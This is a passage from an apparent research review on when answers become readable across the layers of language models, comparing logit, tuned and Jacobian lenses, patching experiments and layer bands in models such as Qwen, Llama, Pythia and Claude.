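Accuracy is a better indicator of the layers at which reasoning happens. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length, but those models did badly on the task, so there was little reasoning whose timing could be measured.

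In almost all the models, the combined probability of the family words fell again in the final layers. The most striking case was Phi-4-Reasoning on ten-relation stories. Up to 50% of its readings were correct at intermediate layers, but only 10% of its final outputs were, and it often printed a blank line of underscores instead. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the model's chat format. A "from here on" criterion would record no onset for these answers, although the unembedding could decode them several layers before the end.

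#### Following the information between positions

Curth and colleagues also traced how the relations reach the final position. They changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer from $a$ to $b$, and then copied a single vector from the original run into the altered one. If $d$ is the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$, the recovery score is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{altered}}}\right\}.$$

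If $d$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after copying, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A high score at the changed word means that the model has not yet moved the relation to other positions or will read it from that word in a later layer, while a high score at the final position means that the relation is already represented there.

In longer stories, information about the relations tended to move out of their own positions at earlier layers. It also reached the final position earlier on average, except in stories with more varied relations. So the models started combining information earlier on harder problems, even where the logit lens showed the answer later. The answer's onset layer doesn't reflect this earlier computation, and neither lens would recover it from the final position alone.

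#### What training does to the logit lens's onset

The logit lens has its own ambiguity, as Curth and colleagues showed when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they trained only a small number of extra parameters in the attention layers, the family words appeared at about the same depth as before. When they updated every weight, the words appeared much earlier, especially in larger models, which also lost their ability to model ordinary text.

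The fully retrained models may have solved the stories in earlier layers, or they may have started storing answers in the directions that $W_U$ reads in earlier layers, since they no longer had to keep those layers useful for other text. The logit lens cannot distinguish these explanations. Curth and colleagues suggest that such training differences could also explain why the original model families become readable at such different depths.

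### Comparing depth with training time

One way to test an onset is to check whether it predicts something measured without a lens. Belrose and colleagues defined a question's prediction depth as the layer after which the lens's top answer stops changing. Using 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B, they compared this depth with the point in training after which the model's own top answer stopped changing. If both measure difficulty, questions the model learned late should also have a greater prediction depth.

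With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so harder questions seemed to need more layers under the tuned lens but fewer under the logit lens.

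This correlation is good evidence that tuned-lens depths reflect something about the model, but they may not reflect difficulty alone. A model that favours one option regardless of the question will settle on it early in both training and the network, which would produce a positive correlation by itself.

### Layer bands in Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the layers more broadly, using the Jacobian lens. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they show abstract concepts, which often persist across neighbouring positions. In the last layers, they show the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscientific theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes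 at once.

The first boundary marks the depth where several statistics change together. The readings start to concentrate on a few tokens, the same top word begins to recur at nearby positions, and the lens's directions spread out to fill most of the residual stream. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero for most of the early band, then rises slowly through the middle band and sharply in the last few layers.

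All these statistics come from the lens, so a defect in the lens could shift them all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore give two possible explanations for the early noise. The early vectors may contain no concepts that the model could put into words and a linear readout could find, or they may contain such concepts but the Jacobian lens fails to show them.

They tested whether the boundary matters to the model by giving it ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They then measured how far the resulting vector had moved from one pure country to the other at each layer:

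$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}.$$

This measure doesn't involve the lens. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, $s$ was roughly proportional to the mixture in early layers, so a 30% mixture lay about 30% of the way along. From around 38% of the depth, the vector lay near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$.

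The result supports the boundary, since the model seems to settle on one reading of an ambiguous word at about the depth where the lens becomes legible. But it also suggests that the early layers hold information. Their vectors already distinguish the two countries along a line, while in the very first layers the lens ranks neither country highly, even for unmixed input. For words in the prompt, at least some of the early noise must therefore come from the lens. Concepts that the model has to infer could still be absent until later layers.

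The exact boundaries may not carry over to other models. Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, which they say makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is more gradual. In the Dallas questions on Gemma, the Jacobian lens showed the state's name at a median of about 21% of the depth. The choice of criterion may explain part of the difference, because finding one known word in the top five is an easier test than finding that readings are coherent in general.

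### Sources of agreement and disagreement

The depth at which answers appear depends on the lens, as Lombardo and colleagues showed most clearly by applying two lenses to the same vectors. In the first fifth of the network, the tuned lens ranked the final token first at up to 35% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. The depth also depends on the task. Using the tuned lens and the same criterion throughout, Gupta and colleagues found that answers first appeared at layers ranging from 5 for determiners to 27 for the first token of a long name.

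In Gupta and colleagues' tests, valid options reach the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, while family words in the stories become readable about two thirds of the way through. Both results measure when a model narrows its output to the right kind of word, but Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens with worked examples in the prompt, and the story tests used the logit lens with none. Running both lenses on both sets of prompts would show how much of the gap is due to the lens.

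The studies agree most about the last layers. In Claude, the readings shift from concepts to the next token. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the writes grow up to ten times larger and the logit lens begins to catch up with the tuned lens. In the family stories, the probability of the expected answers falls and the output distribution spreads out again. All three results suggest that the last layers mainly prepare the output, though this preparation can evidently worsen an answer that was already readable.

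This last stage looks smaller in Claude, at about 8% of the depth, than in Lombardo and colleagues' models, at 21%, but percentages may exaggerate the difference. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last stage had about the same number of layers regardless of depth, and in OLMo2 it grew by only about one layer for every nine added to the model. A last stage of six layers would be 21% of a 28-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one.
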